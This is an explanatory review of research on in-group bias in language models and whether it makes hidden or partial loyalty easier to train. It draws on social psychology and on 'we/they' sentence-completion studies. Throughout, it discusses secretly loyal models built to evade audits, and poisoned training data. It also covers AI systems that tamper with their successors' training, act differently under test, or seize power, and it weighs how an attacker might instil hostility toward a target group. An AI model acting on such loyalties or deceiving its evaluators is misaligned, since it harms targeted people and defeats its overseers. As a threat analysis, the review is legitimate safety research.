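# In-group bias in language models and whether it makes partial loyalty easier to train

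## What partial loyalty is and why group bias might matter for it

In-group bias is the tendency to treat or describe one's own group better than other groups. Social psychologists have studied it in people since at least the 1970s, and in the last few years researchers have reported something similar in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from human writing, much of which is about "us" and "them". This raises the safety question of whether someone could make an AI hostile to named outsiders while it stays faithful to whoever it serves, and whether training on such writing would make that easier.

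An agent's in-group is the group it belongs to, or the one an experimenter treats it as belonging to, and any other group is an out-group. In-group favouritism means treating or describing one's own group better than others. A parent who saves the best slice of cake for her own child shows favouritism without wishing the neighbour's child any harm. Out-group hostility means treating or describing another group negatively, not just preferring one's own. A model could show a lot of favouritism and no hostility, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

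### How a language model is made

Developers start with an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some of the harmful material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, describes how they then train a neural network on this material. A language model is trained to predict what comes next in a document. Each time it predicts wrongly, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. After weeks or months, this produces a base model, which only continues text.

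A model can pick up group attitudes at this point, because predicting text well requires some grasp of who is speaking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he has been quietly pursuing himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what Linda believes and what David wants. The same holds for a political argument on a web forum, where the next post depends on which side its writer is on and how that side talks about the other. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way personas. These presumably include many partisans, soldiers and football fans.

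A base model makes a poor assistant, so developers post-train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting the weights to make the responses they prefer more likely. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind the public uses. Post-training can change group bias again. Raters who mark down slurs would tend to reduce open hostility, but they might leave milder favouritism alone or add some of their own.

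Marks and colleagues think that post-training mostly selects and refines one persona, the helpful assistant, and leaves the model's underlying concepts largely unchanged. If so, the model still has the concepts it would need to play a partisan character. This may not stay true, however. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same idea, raises the worry that longer and more intensive post-training will make models less like characters from human text. Group bias from that text might then matter less.

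People other than the developer can keep training a finished model. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen body of text, is cheap by the field's standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it without the developer seeing. Prompting is even easier, because a user only has to write an instruction such as "you are a proud citizen of this country", and the weights don't change. Many AI agents, meaning models that software equips to plan and act over many steps, also keep a stored profile and a memory of past interactions. Text in either place works much like a persistent prompt.

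An experiment from January 2026 suggests that a restraint learned at one stage of training can mask a bias learned at another. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 64 AI agents into two groups and had them divide points between recipients, where a gain for one meant a loss for the other. The agents favored their own group, but this bias disappeared when they were told that the other group consisted entirely of humans. Wang and colleagues think the models absorbed the bias from human text and that a separate norm about treating humans suppressed it. That's plausible, but they varied the payoffs and the description of the groups, not how the models were trained, so where the bias and the norm came from remains a guess.

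### Partial loyalty, secret loyalty and obedience

Partial loyalty is a disposition to serve one principal faithfully while being indifferent or hostile to chosen others. The principal is the person or organisation whose interests or instructions the AI is meant to serve. The AI doesn't need to feel anything to be loyal in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its discussion of loyalty, gives the lawyer as an example of zealous but unsentimental loyalty. The comparison works quite well for AI because partial loyalty depends on whose interests the AI's conduct advances.

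Partial loyalty differs from ordinary obedience. If a user asks for a nasty letter to a neighbour and the assistant writes it, the assistant is being obedient, perhaps too obedient, but it would help the neighbour just as well if he logged in later. A partially loyal assistant would serve the neighbour worse without anyone in that conversation asking it to. This suggests testing for partial loyalty by holding the request fixed, changing who makes it or whom it concerns, and checking whether the quality of the help changes.

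*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without this loyalty being disclosed to operators, auditors or users. Here the term covers only loyalties that someone deliberately put into the model. A model can be both partially and secretly loyal, or only one of the two. For example, a military robot that openly ranks one leader's orders above everyone else's safety is partially loyal but not secretly loyal. A shopping assistant that quietly steers customers to one company is secretly loyal, though it may not treat anyone as an enemy.

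Loyalty to a single actor gets attention mainly because it could concentrate power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) makes this argument in detail, for AI systems far more capable than those that existed at the time. Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. Replacing them with AI systems that answer to one person would remove that check. The argument doesn't require anyone to demand blind obedience outright. In one scenario, officials buy robot soldiers under time pressure and have them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders.

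Kwon and colleagues distinguish open loyalties, which a company writes into its published rules for a model, from hidden ones. Governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, but hidden ones escape all three. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into open-weight models, in forms that evade black-box auditing (testing a model only through its inputs and outputs). The essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* refers to scenarios in which secretly loyal systems automate AI research, tamper with their successors' training so that the loyalty carries over, and eventually seize power for whoever they serve.

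None of these arguments depends on out-group hostility. A system that obeys one person will act against whomever that person names, and a would-be dictator might prefer an AI that isn't already hostile to anyone. Built-in hostility would matter more where the principal can't give orders, as with a hidden loyalty that must act unprompted inside someone else's organisation. States are perhaps the most natural case, because governments, unlike most company executives, tend to have adversaries. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* raises the possibility of a foreign government subverting a widely used American model while the US remains largely unaware.

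### The substrate claim

The substrate claim is that group bias learned from human text makes it easier to train partial loyalty into a language model and to keep it contained, meaning that the hostility stays on its intended target.

The persona selection model suggests why in-group bias might make partial loyalty easier to train. Marks and colleagues suggest asking of any training example what sort of character would give this response to this input, and they predict that training will make the assistant more like that character. Suppose the examples combine contempt for one country with scrupulous service to another. A patriot at war fits them well. Human writing contains many such people, and many of them are honest and kind to their own side. If a model has already learned that character, a few examples might be enough to elicit it, and the good behaviour towards its own side would not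 need separate training. But a generally cruel person who is polite to his employer fits the same examples. If training selects that character, there is no particular reason to expect the hostility to stay limited to the country the attacker chose.

The claim splits into four, and any of them could fail while others hold.

Presence is the claim that language models have in-group bias. There is already fairly good support for it. *Truth or Tribe* (2026), a study of agents that speak as assigned characters, cites earlier findings of human-like social identity biases in language models. The claim would be weakened if models wrote equally warmly about "we" and "they" once researchers had controlled for the topic. For practical purposes, it would also be weakened if the gap in warmth appeared in base models but not in the instruction-tuned ones that people use.

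Shiftability is the claim that prompting or fine-tuning can change who a model counts as "us" and how strong its bias is. An attacker needs the bias to be shiftable because the in-group a model picks up from its training text is unlikely to be the attacker's own. The claim would be wrong if a model kept favouring the same groups whatever identity prompting or fine-tuning gave it. Most attackers would then have to train against the bias.

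Ease of instilling, the claim that group bias makes target-specific hostility easier to train, is the hardest of the four to test because it is a comparison. Showing that 1,000 hostile examples make a model hostile is weak evidence for it, since fine-tuning can also teach arbitrary behaviors that have no basis in long-standing human tendencies. For example, Marks and colleagues describe a model that answered in German when told to respond as "Pangolin", after training on paraphrases of a sentence stating that Pangolin does so, with no demonstrations. A useful experiment would train the same hostility into two models that start with different amounts of group bias and count the examples each one needs. It could instead use one model and two targets, a traditional rival and an equally well-known group with no history of rivalry. If the counts were about the same, the ease claim would be false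 even if presence and shiftability were both true.

A further difficulty is that bias and loyalty may be quite different things to train. In the LessWrong discussion under *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the essay's author said the hard part was getting a model to pursue a principal's interests as a goal through training data alone. The author contrasted this with existing backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a trigger, which tend to involve something simpler, such as executing a specific line of code. The author suspected that loyalty might take significantly more poisoned data. An attacker could, for instance, train a model to give unusually full advice to users who say they want to help the Chinese Communist Party, but the author was uncertain what the model would learn from such narrow data. Speaking warmly of a group is very different from planning on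 its behalf, so group bias might make a model sound loyal but leave most of the training still to be done.

Containment can fail in three ways, and evidence of any of them would count against the claim, at least for the model and training method in question. First, hostility can spread to other groups. Human groups overlap, and some contain others, so hostility to a country may extend to its emigrants, its allies or people who merely share its language. Even an attacker who didn't care about the extra victims would probably care about the greater risk of discovery.

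Hostility can also spread to other kinds of behaviour, as in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples produces broadly harmful behaviour. A model that learned contempt for one group might give everyone dangerous advice. Kwon and colleagues contrast secret loyalties with emergent misalignment because secret loyalties have specific principals. But loyalty to a specific principal is what the attacker intends, and training may not produce it.

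An attacker should worry most that the bias will turn the model against its principal. Wang and colleagues found that agents could still treat humans as the out-group when they were uncertain whether the other party was really human. If a model's in-group turns out to be other AI systems, its human principal is in the out-group, and strengthening the bias makes the principal less safe. Forethought makes a related point that coup leaders who unwittingly rely on deceptively misaligned AI might succeed for a while before the systems seize power themselves. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* thought such a leader would be especially vulnerable, since most humans would oppose the plan and the leader couldn't easily use them to keep the AI in check.

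Human-like loyalty might cause a milder version of the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the object of loyalty can forfeit it through serious failure, and that a more important claim can override it. Human text describes defectors and whistleblowers as well as patriots, so a model that learned loyalty from that text may also have learned these limits on it.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

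Research on human groups helps predict how a good imitator of people should behave. It includes minimal-group experiments, which sort people by a meaningless label and then measure whom they favour. This research doesn't show whether any given model has the same bias. Output tests, in which researchers have a model complete sentences about "we" and "they", check for the bias directly and are easy to run on many models. However, they don't measure how a model makes decisions, and a model could write warmly about "we" while treating everybody alike.

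Prompt experiments assign the model an identity and measure what changes, so they test how easily a prompt can shift its bias. The effects may not outlast the prompt, and they reveal little about how hard it would be to train the same bias into the model. Agent experiments come closer to measuring behaviour, because the model has to allocate something or choose a side. *Truth or Tribe* criticises earlier studies of in-group favouritism for relying on limited, static scenarios and rarely examining it in large-scale conversation. Simulations with many agents partly address this criticism, although the groups and the points at stake are usually invented.

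Only training experiments can test ease and containment directly, and they need the right comparisons. A study of containment also has to check all three directions, since a model that shows no hostility toward neighbouring groups might still give bad medical advice. Even a clear result may not hold in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release don't reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards, and it notes that models now more often distinguish tests from deployment. This makes hostility toward a particular group harder to test for, because a model might show it only when it treats the target as real.

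Deployed systems avoid that problem, but the causes of their biases are hard to trace. Developers publish little about how they train their most advanced models, so an outsider who catches a chatbot treating one group worse than another usually can't tell whether the cause was the text it was first trained on, the raters, a hidden instruction or a deliberate plan.

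## What research on human groups predicts

Social psychologists have found that people favour their own group even when they have little reason to. They disagree about why, and each explanation implies something different about a model that imitates people.

### The minimal-group experiments

An older line of research attributed hostility between groups to competition over scarce resources such as money, power or prestige. In its best-known studies, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif let boys at summer camps make friends, then assigned the friends to opposing groups. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, mention how easily this ended the friendships. But the boys in each group also lived together and competed as a team, so it was hard to tell how much of this was necessary to produce the hostility.

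Henri Tajfel, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, tried to create groups whose members had nothing in common but a label. Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments* describes the first experiment, in which 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots had flashed onto a screen. The experimenters then told each boy that he belonged to a group such as "overestimators" or "underestimators", but they had actually assigned the groups at random.

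Next, each boy filled in a booklet of matrices. Each matrix was a row of boxes, and each box held two numbers. The top number was a payment to one boy and the bottom number a payment to another, in tenths of a penny, so picking a box set both payments. The boy choosing never received either payment, and he knew only each recipient's code number and group. When both recipients belonged to the same group, whether it was the chooser's own or the other one, the boys chose roughly fair splits. When there was one recipient from each group, a large majority gave more to the member of their own group.

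Tajfel designed a second experiment to find out what the boys wanted. The boys judged 12 paintings, and the experimenters assigned them, again at random, to a "Klee group" or a "Kandinsky group". Each new matrix had 13 boxes. In one matrix, the first box gave 7 points to a member of the boy's own group and 1 to a member of the other group. With each step to the right, his own group gained 1 point and the other group gained 2, so the middle box gave 13 to each and the last box gave 19 and 25. A boy who wanted as much money as possible for his own group should have picked the last box, which also paid out the most in total. The first box made sense only for a boy who wanted his group to be ahead, because it put his group 6 points in front but gave his groupmate 12 points fewer than the last box.

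Tajfel, Billig and colleagues published the experiments in 1971 as *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*. The total paid out had no significant effect on the boys' choices, while profit for their own group had some effect. Seeking the largest gap in their group's favour had the clearest effect, even when it meant giving up money. Tajfel and Turner report that fairness also influenced choices, so the boys did not all pick 7 and 1. Many were presumably compromising between several aims.

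A boy might want a large gap because he wants to hurt the other group or because he wants to win, and the matrices don't separate these motives well. But several of the experiments found something that looks a bit like hostility. When participants divided money between two members of the out-group, they gave out less in total than they did for two members of their own group, even though giving more would have cost their own group nothing.

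Some psychologists suspected that participants were doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that very few participants guessed the hypothesis, and that those who did sometimes acted against it. They added that even if the suspicion were right, it would not explain why a hint about groups produces competition so readily, when participants could have cooperated to get as much money as possible from the experimenters. The suspicion is harder to dismiss for language models. Many textbooks describe Tajfel's experiments, so a model that reads about a Klee group and a Kandinsky group might reproduce the result from memory.

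The effect extends beyond English schoolboys. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes a 2025 study that found it in all 20 countries tested, although its size varied. The paper also mentions an experiment in which Americans showed a larger effect than Japanese participants. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, found a similar bias in almost every country they studied when groups were defined by nationality instead of an arbitrary label. Text from nearly any country therefore probably contains some of this bias, and a model might show more or less of it depending on whose text it learned from.

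### Social identity theory

Tajfel returned from a German prisoner-of-war camp in 1945 to find that hardly anyone he had known before the war, including his family, was still alive. According to *Ins and Outs*, the Dublin Review of Books' review of Rupert Brown's biography of him, Tajfel hoped his theory might help explain what they had suffered.

The theory, which he developed with John Turner, assumes that people want to think well of themselves. Part of their self-image comes from the groups they see themselves as belonging to, and Tajfel and Turner call this part their social identity. People judge a group by comparing it with other groups, so they can feel better about themselves by helping their own group come out ahead. This would explain why the boys gave up money. They could compare the groups only by how much each received, so a small sum with a lead did more for their group's standing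 than a large sum without one.

Tajfel and Turner expected the effect to depend on three conditions. Members must see the group as part of who they are, not just be labelled as members by other people. They must be able to compare the groups on something they value, and they must regard the other group as a relevant rival, often because it is similar or close by. Turner tested some of this with 144 male undergraduates, who held discussions in groups of three and then rated the groups' work. The arts students, who believed the discussion measured an ability important to them, favoured their own group more than the science students, who didn't think the ability was important. On some measures, students were also more biased against a group from their own side of the university than against one from the other side.

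These findings could apply to a language model even if it has no self-esteem. If the people in its training text favour their group most when they identify with it and have a close rival, a model that imitates them well should do the same. It should then show more bias when speaking as a devoted citizen than when given an arbitrary label, and more bias against a neighbouring country than against a remote one. This would help an attacker whose target is the principal's obvious rival, but it would help much less if people don't normally compare the target with the principal's group.

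Some cases are awkward for the theory. Tajfel and Turner cite a lot of evidence that members of subordinate groups often disparaged their own group and admired the dominant one, at least until they began to question their position. Members who are unhappy with their group may also try to improve its standing, or they may leave. Brown calls the theory "frustratingly ambiguous" in places, which seems fair. If a disadvantaged member might respond in any of these ways, we need to know quite a lot about how an AI represents its own position before we can use the theory to predict anything about it.

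### In-group love and out-group hate

Marilynn Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argued that favouring one's own group doesn't require hating anyone else. People depend on cooperation, and groups help them decide whom to trust, so a lot of discrimination may consist of keeping trust and help for insiders. She drew on a survey of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, in which a group's regard for itself had almost no relation to the distance it kept from other groups. But Brewer thought in-group love could turn into hate, for example when a group feels threatened, believes itself morally superior or has leaders who gain from stirring up fear. An attacker who wanted a model to be hostile to outsiders could write any of these conditions into training data, but this would take work beyond training the model to favour a group.

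It's difficult to test Brewer's argument with a task in which helping one side hurts the other. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) designed a game that avoids this problem. It has two groups of three players, and each player gets some tokens, which he can keep or put into either of two pools. Suppose a token is worth 2 points to a player who keeps it. If he puts it into the within-group pool, he and his two groupmates each get 1 point, so he ends up 1 point worse off than if he had kept it. The between-group pool gives his group the same points but also takes 1 point from each member of the other group, so he has no reason to choose it over the within-group pool unless he wants to harm the other group or get further ahead of it.

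Players put almost all of their contributions into the within-group pool, which helped their own group without harming the other. When group members could talk beforehand, they gave more to this pool but no more to the harmful between-group pool. Halevy and colleagues compared this with an older game in which players could help their group only through the between-group pool, so their contributions could easily look like hatred of their rivals. In a later experiment, groups played repeatedly, half after a period of heightened conflict and half after peaceful coexistence, and having the harmless option significantly reduced conflict between groups. The AI agents that Wang and colleagues studied, like players in the older game, had no harmless option, so their favouritism isn't good evidence of hostility.

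Laboratory groups have no real grievances, so Weisel and Böhm, in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, ran the game with football fans and supporters of political parties. Participants were generally reluctant to harm the other side, except where the groups were divided over morality. In another version, players chose whether helping their own group would also benefit the other group. Here, stronger enmity did make people less willing to help outsiders. So an AI that withholds help from outsiders may be closer to ordinary human behaviour than one that attacks them. It would also be harder to catch, because bad advice can look like an honest mistake.

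Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) pooled experiments on cooperation in a meta-analysis. People cooperated more with in-group members than with out-group members, and the difference was real but not large, averaging 0.32 standard deviations (d = 0.32). Assuming bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen decision about an in-group member would be more cooperative than a randomly chosen decision about an out-group member roughly 59% of the time. The meta-analysis also supported the view that people discriminated because they favoured their own group, not because they wanted to harm outsiders. Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies*.

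This is fairly good evidence against one version of the substrate claim. If a model's group bias is mostly favouritism, training the model to be hostile to a target would mean adding something the bias doesn't contain.

### Expected reciprocity and group norms

Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues proposed that people favour their own group because they expect its members to favour them back. In Tajfel's experiments each boy's own earnings came from the other boys' choices, so favouring a groupmate could be part of an unspoken exchange. When Yamagishi's team paid participants a fixed sum that didn't depend on anyone else's choices, the favouritism largely disappeared.

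Balliet and colleagues found that favouritism was stronger when people's outcomes depended on one another (d = 0.42) than when one person simply divided money (d = 0.19), and stronger when both sides knew each other's group than when only one did. Expected reciprocity accounts for both differences, but it doesn't so easily explain why some favouritism remained when the recipient could give nothing back. *Large-scale cross-societal examination of real- and minimal-group biases*, a plan for a large international study, takes the middle position that the minimal-group effect depends at least in part on expecting good treatment from fellow group members. Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm*, mention recent work suggesting that nobody can fully separate the effects of expected reciprocity from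 those of the group label.

If models learned reciprocity, a chatbot that answers a one-off question should show little favouritism, because the user can't return the favour. Agents that deal with each other repeatedly and keep a memory should show more. A researcher could test this by telling an agent that the other party doesn't know the agent's group and checking whether the bias shrinks. Loyalty based on reciprocity would be unreliable for an attacker, since someone else could offer the agent a better deal.

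Romano and colleagues found that concern for reputation made people more cooperative with both insiders and outsiders. A model that had learned this pattern might treat outsiders better whenever its context suggested that someone was watching, which would complicate testing.

The other main rival to social identity theory is that people follow the norms of their group. This is close to Tajfel's first explanation in 1971, when he and his colleagues suggested that the boys had learned a "generic" norm about how to treat outsiders and applied it to groups that meant nothing. Jetten, Spears and Manstead (1996) varied whether a participant's group supposedly tended to be fair or to discriminate, and participants' choices generally moved towards the group's norm. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe a later review with similar results, in which reminders of loyalty or competition increased the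 bias and an emphasis on equality reduced it. Some researchers similarly explain the favouritism of AI agents as conformity to what other members of their group do.

The norm account is probably the most plausible of the three for a model trained on text, because people often write down their norms, whereas it's unclear what a model would gain from self-esteem or from having favors returned. It is also the most encouraging account for an attacker, because a norm can specify who deserves hostility and who doesn't. A soldier, for example, may shoot at enemy troops and still be expected to protect enemy civilians. But if a few sentences are enough to give a model such a norm, somebody else might be able to replace it just as easily. Developers who train a model to treat everyone fairly also give it a competing norm.

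### Generalized prejudice

Most of the experiments above measure average behavior. Research on how people differ gives less reason to hope for containment.

Gordon Allport (1954), in *The Nature of Prejudice*, thought it one of the best-established facts in the field that people who reject one out-group tend to reject others. Part of his evidence came from Eugene Hartley, who had asked American students about a long list of groups. Three of the groups, the Danireans, the Pireneans and the Wallonians, didn't exist. Students who disliked real minorities tended to dislike the invented ones too, although no one could have had a grievance against them. The same test might work on a language model. If training it to be hostile to one country also made it hostile to the Danireans, the hostility would clearly have spread beyond that country.

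Later surveys found much the same pattern with better statistics. Zick and colleagues (2008), in *The Syndrome of Group-Focused Enmity*, analysed German surveys and found that prejudices against immigrants, Jews, Muslims, homeless people and several other groups correlated strongly enough to suggest a common core. Psychologists often link this core to social dominance orientation, the belief that society should have a hierarchy of groups. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues note that people who score high on it also discriminate more in minimal-group experiments, though personality predicts behaviour in these experiments only weakly.

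These correlations matter a lot if training selects a character who fits the examples, as Marks and colleagues think. In human text, someone who writes contemptuously about one minority is more likely than average to be contemptuous of others, so an attacker who wanted a loyal model hostile to only one group might get one that is bigoted more generally. The attacker could add examples of warmth towards other groups, but would have to think of the groups that matter in advance.

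A correlation across people doesn't show that making someone hostile to one group makes them hostile to others. A little evidence suggests that a person's attitude toward one group does spread to others. Pettigrew (2009) found that people who had contact with one out-group often felt better about other out-groups they hadn't met, but his data came from surveys, so the direction of cause is uncertain. It's also unclear whether hostility would spread the way friendliness seems to.

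Bergh, Akrami and colleagues (2016) questioned whether generalized prejudice is about out-groups at all. Women and overweight people who scored high on it tended to devalue their own groups. Personality also predicted attitudes to low-status groups much better than attitudes to high-status ones. This suggests that the common core is contempt for people with little power or status, including those in one's own group. A model that an attacker trains to despise a vulnerable minority might therefore also despise vulnerable people among the principal's own supporters. Hostility to a rival of equal standing, such as another large state, might be easier to confine to its target. The human research doesn't settle this, but it is a reason to test both kinds of target.

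### From membership to loyalty

Even a strong and well-contained group bias wouldn't by itself amount to loyalty to a principal, partly because the principal may be a single person. Tajfel and Turner place social behaviour on a scale from treating people purely as individuals, as old friends nearly do, to treating them purely as members of groups, as soldiers of opposing armies do in battle. Hostility to a country belongs near the group end of the scale, but devotion to one chief executive looks more like a personal relationship. An attacker who wanted both would be relying on two different kinds of human behaviour, and the experiments on groups cover only the first.

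Belonging to a group also doesn't imply obeying its leader. A committed party member may try to remove the party leader because she cares about the party. Most of the experiments described here measured how people divided money or whether they cooperated, and nobody in them gave the participants orders, so they provide very little evidence about whether an in-group member would carry out an instruction he thought was wrong or keep a secret for someone. Group members do face pressure to stay loyal. Tajfel and Turner observe that people despise traitors more as a conflict intensifies, and a model could have learned this from text. But contempt for traitors protects the group, and a leader who betrays the group could become a target of that contempt.

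The model must also count itself as "one of us", because social identity theory holds that a label from outside isn't enough. A company can call its model a member of the team while the model still represents itself as a tool, a servant or a member of a separate group of AIs. The attacker's plan might still work in that case. Members of subordinate groups have often favoured the dominant group over their own, so a model might favour humans, or its owners, without counting itself among them. But in Tajfel and Turner's account, this deference often ended when members began to question why they had low status.

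One contrary argument is that a model might become loyal to its creators without anyone training it to be. Training text contains many examples of loyalty to one's makers, such as children who are loyal to their parents and fictional robots that are loyal to the engineers who built them. A model can usually identify the company that made it, so "help the people who made me" is a simple goal for it to pick up. Training could also reward this loyalty by accident if answers that pleased the company's leadership tended to score well. Something like this may have happened when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before giving an answer. Accidental loyalty could make deliberately trained loyalty easier to excuse as a quirk of training.

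This argument is plausible, but it supports less than the substrate claim needs. Fiction also contains many creations that turn on their makers, such as Frankenstein's creature, and it's hard to predict whether training would favour the loyal characters or the rebellious ones. "Creators" is vague, since it could mean the chief executive, the whole company or everyone whose writing went into the model. A dishonest executive at the company that made the model could build on this loyalty, whereas a foreign government trying to subvert the same model would have to overcome it. Loyalty to a creator also doesn't imply hostility to any particular enemy, so the hostile half of partial loyalty would still need training.

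The table sets out what a model should do if it had learned the behaviour that each theory describes.

| Theory | Presence | Shiftability | Ease of instilling hostility | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social identity | Bias even with a bare label | High if the model identifies with the new group | Some help against a close rival | Moderate; other close rivals may also suffer |
| In-group love | Favouritism with little hostility | Not specified | Little help unless the attacker adds a threat | Good by default, as there is little hostility to spread |
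| Expected reciprocity | Bias mainly where favours can come back | High, following the payoffs | Little help | Unstable, because outsiders can offer a better deal |
| Group norms | Bias where the norm allows it | High, for defenders as well as attackers | Most help where text already treats the target as an enemy | As narrow as the norm, while the norm lasts |
| Generalized prejudice | Some characters hostile to many groups | Depends on which character training selects | Easy to get hostility, hard to limit it to one target | Poor, especially for low-status targets |

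## Tests of what models say about "we" and "they"

A simple test for group bias in a language model is to start a sentence with "we" or "they" and see how the model finishes it. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to 77 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to early 2024 models such as Google's Gemma. A 2023 preprint of the study covers 56 models and gives more detailed tables.

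### The sentence-completion test

Hu and colleagues gave each base model only the words "We are" or "They are" and let it continue for up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). They threw out very short sentences and any that shared a run of five words with another. This removed 40 to 70% of the output, so they kept generating text until each model had at least 1,000 usable sentences for each prompt.

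Most chatbots can't take the test in this form. Given the bare prompt, GPT-4 typically replied that the message seemed to have been cut off. When asked to finish the sentence, chatbots mostly produced near-identical lines about being ready for any challenge. So Hu and colleagues showed these models a random sentence from the web and then asked for a new sentence starting with "We are" or "They are". Most base models and most chatbots therefore took slightly different tests, and the difference matters.

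A smaller model, which other researchers had trained to recognise the tone of tweets, then labelled every sentence positive, neutral or negative. Ten other ways of scoring tone gave broadly similar results.

Finally, Hu and colleagues fitted two logistic regressions for each model. A logistic regression estimates how several factors change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. The first was

log-odds(positive) = α + β₁ × (starts with "We") + β₂ × (variety of words) + β₃ × (length)

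Variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Variety and length are controls, because a weak model may write repetitive or rambling sentences whatever the pronoun. The second regression predicted negative sentences instead and replaced "We" with "They". In each regression, e^β₁ is an odds ratio, and a ratio of 1 means the pronoun makes no difference.

Hu and colleagues call the first ratio ingroup solidarity and the second outgroup hostility. Of the 56 models that took the test with the bare prompt, 52 showed ingroup solidarity and 50 showed outgroup hostility. Pooling the models, they report that a "we" sentence was 93% more likely to be positive and a "they" sentence 115% more likely to be negative.

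These percentages refer to odds, not probabilities. The preprint gives the first as an odds ratio of 1.93. If 40% of a model's "they" sentences are positive, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.93 gives odds of 1.29 for "we" sentences, so the share that are positive is 1.29 / (1 + 1.29), or about 56%. If the probability itself were 93% higher, it would be 77%.

The actual shares were close to those in this example. In the preprint's data, 48% of "we" sentences were positive and 12% were negative, compared with 32% and 22% of "they" sentences. Most people would probably notice this gap if they read a few dozen sentences of each kind, but they would also notice that the models were more often positive than negative about "them".

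The gap could arise without bias if "we" and "they" tend to come up in different contexts. Companies call themselves "we" when they advertise, for example. In the preprint, Hu and colleagues sorted the sentences of 51 models into 60 topics and added the topic to the regressions. Favouritism remained in 44 of the models, with an average odds ratio of about 2, and hostility remained in 37, with an average of about 2.34. So topic doesn't explain most of the gap. The 60 topics are fairly coarse, though, and a hotel's advertisement might share a topic with a guest's complaint about it.

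### Why the hostility score is hard to interpret

The second odds ratio compares "they" sentences with "we" sentences, so a model can score high either by writing many negative "they" sentences or by writing very few negative "we" sentences. In the preprint, Gemma-7B has one of the highest hostility scores, 8.42, while OPT-66B, a base model from Meta, scores only 2.01. But OPT-66B wrote 358 negative "they" sentences out of 1,000, and Gemma-7B wrote only 147. Gemma-7B scored higher because only 20 of its "we" sentences were negative, compared with 219 of OPT-66B's. The ranking would therefore be little help in choosing a model to train to be hostile to some group.

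The test also has no neutral baseline, such as sentences about people whom the prompt marked as neither "us" nor "them". Without one, the researchers couldn't check whether "they" sentences were colder than normal or "we" sentences were warmer than normal. A high hostility score could therefore come from favouritism alone, which much of the research on people would predict.

A negative tone doesn't always reflect a negative attitude. Someone who writes "They are starving and nobody is helping" may well be on their side. "They" can also refer to objects, such as a pair of shoes. Some of the sentences are plainly hostile, including one that calls "them" dumb in cruder words, but Hu and colleagues warn that the method isn't meant to classify individual sentences as hostile.

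An attacker would care most about the target, which "they" alone doesn't specify. In a small additional test, Hu and colleagues had GPT-2 complete prompts such as "As women, we are" and "As women, they are", and did the same for men, US Republicans, US Democrats and Cambridge students. The gaps between "we" and "they" were similar to those without a named group. Both prompts in each pair are about the same people, so the difference in warmth came from the pronoun. This is weak evidence that the bias can be shifted between groups, since almost any group can apparently be "we". It also means that these sentences show no existing hostility to women, Republicans or anyone else that an attacker could build on.

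In sentence completion, the model is also continuing text that a bigot might have written, so the result may not carry over to how the model treats people when it acts as an assistant.

### Human text, size and instruction tuning

For comparison, Hu and colleagues collected "We are" and "They are" sentences written by people from four large text collections that developers commonly use for training. In the same analysis, "we" sentences had 68% higher odds of being positive and "they" sentences had 70% higher odds of being negative. Of the 56 models, 44 were statistically indistinguishable from this human average on favouritism and 42 on hostility.

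"Indistinguishable" is a weak result for a single model, because a couple of thousand sentences leave a lot of room for error. When the preprint pooled all the models, the human text's odds ratios were 13% lower than the models' for favouritism and 21% lower for hostility. It's unclear why models would exaggerate the bias in their sources. Still, the resemblance is close enough to make human text the most likely origin of the bias. Hu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments on partisan tweets test this more directly.

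In the 13 model families available in several sizes, favouritism didn't increase with size and hostility increased only very slightly. These models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, but today's largest models are much larger.

Instruction tuning made a bigger difference. GPT-4 showed almost no bias, with odds ratios of 1.04 for favouritism and 1.00 for hostility, where 1 means no bias. Of the 28 tuned models in the preprint's table, 13 showed favouritism at the 0.001 significance level and only two showed hostility, both versions of Dolly 2.0, an early open chatbot. Half of the 28 models had hostility ratios of 1 or lower.

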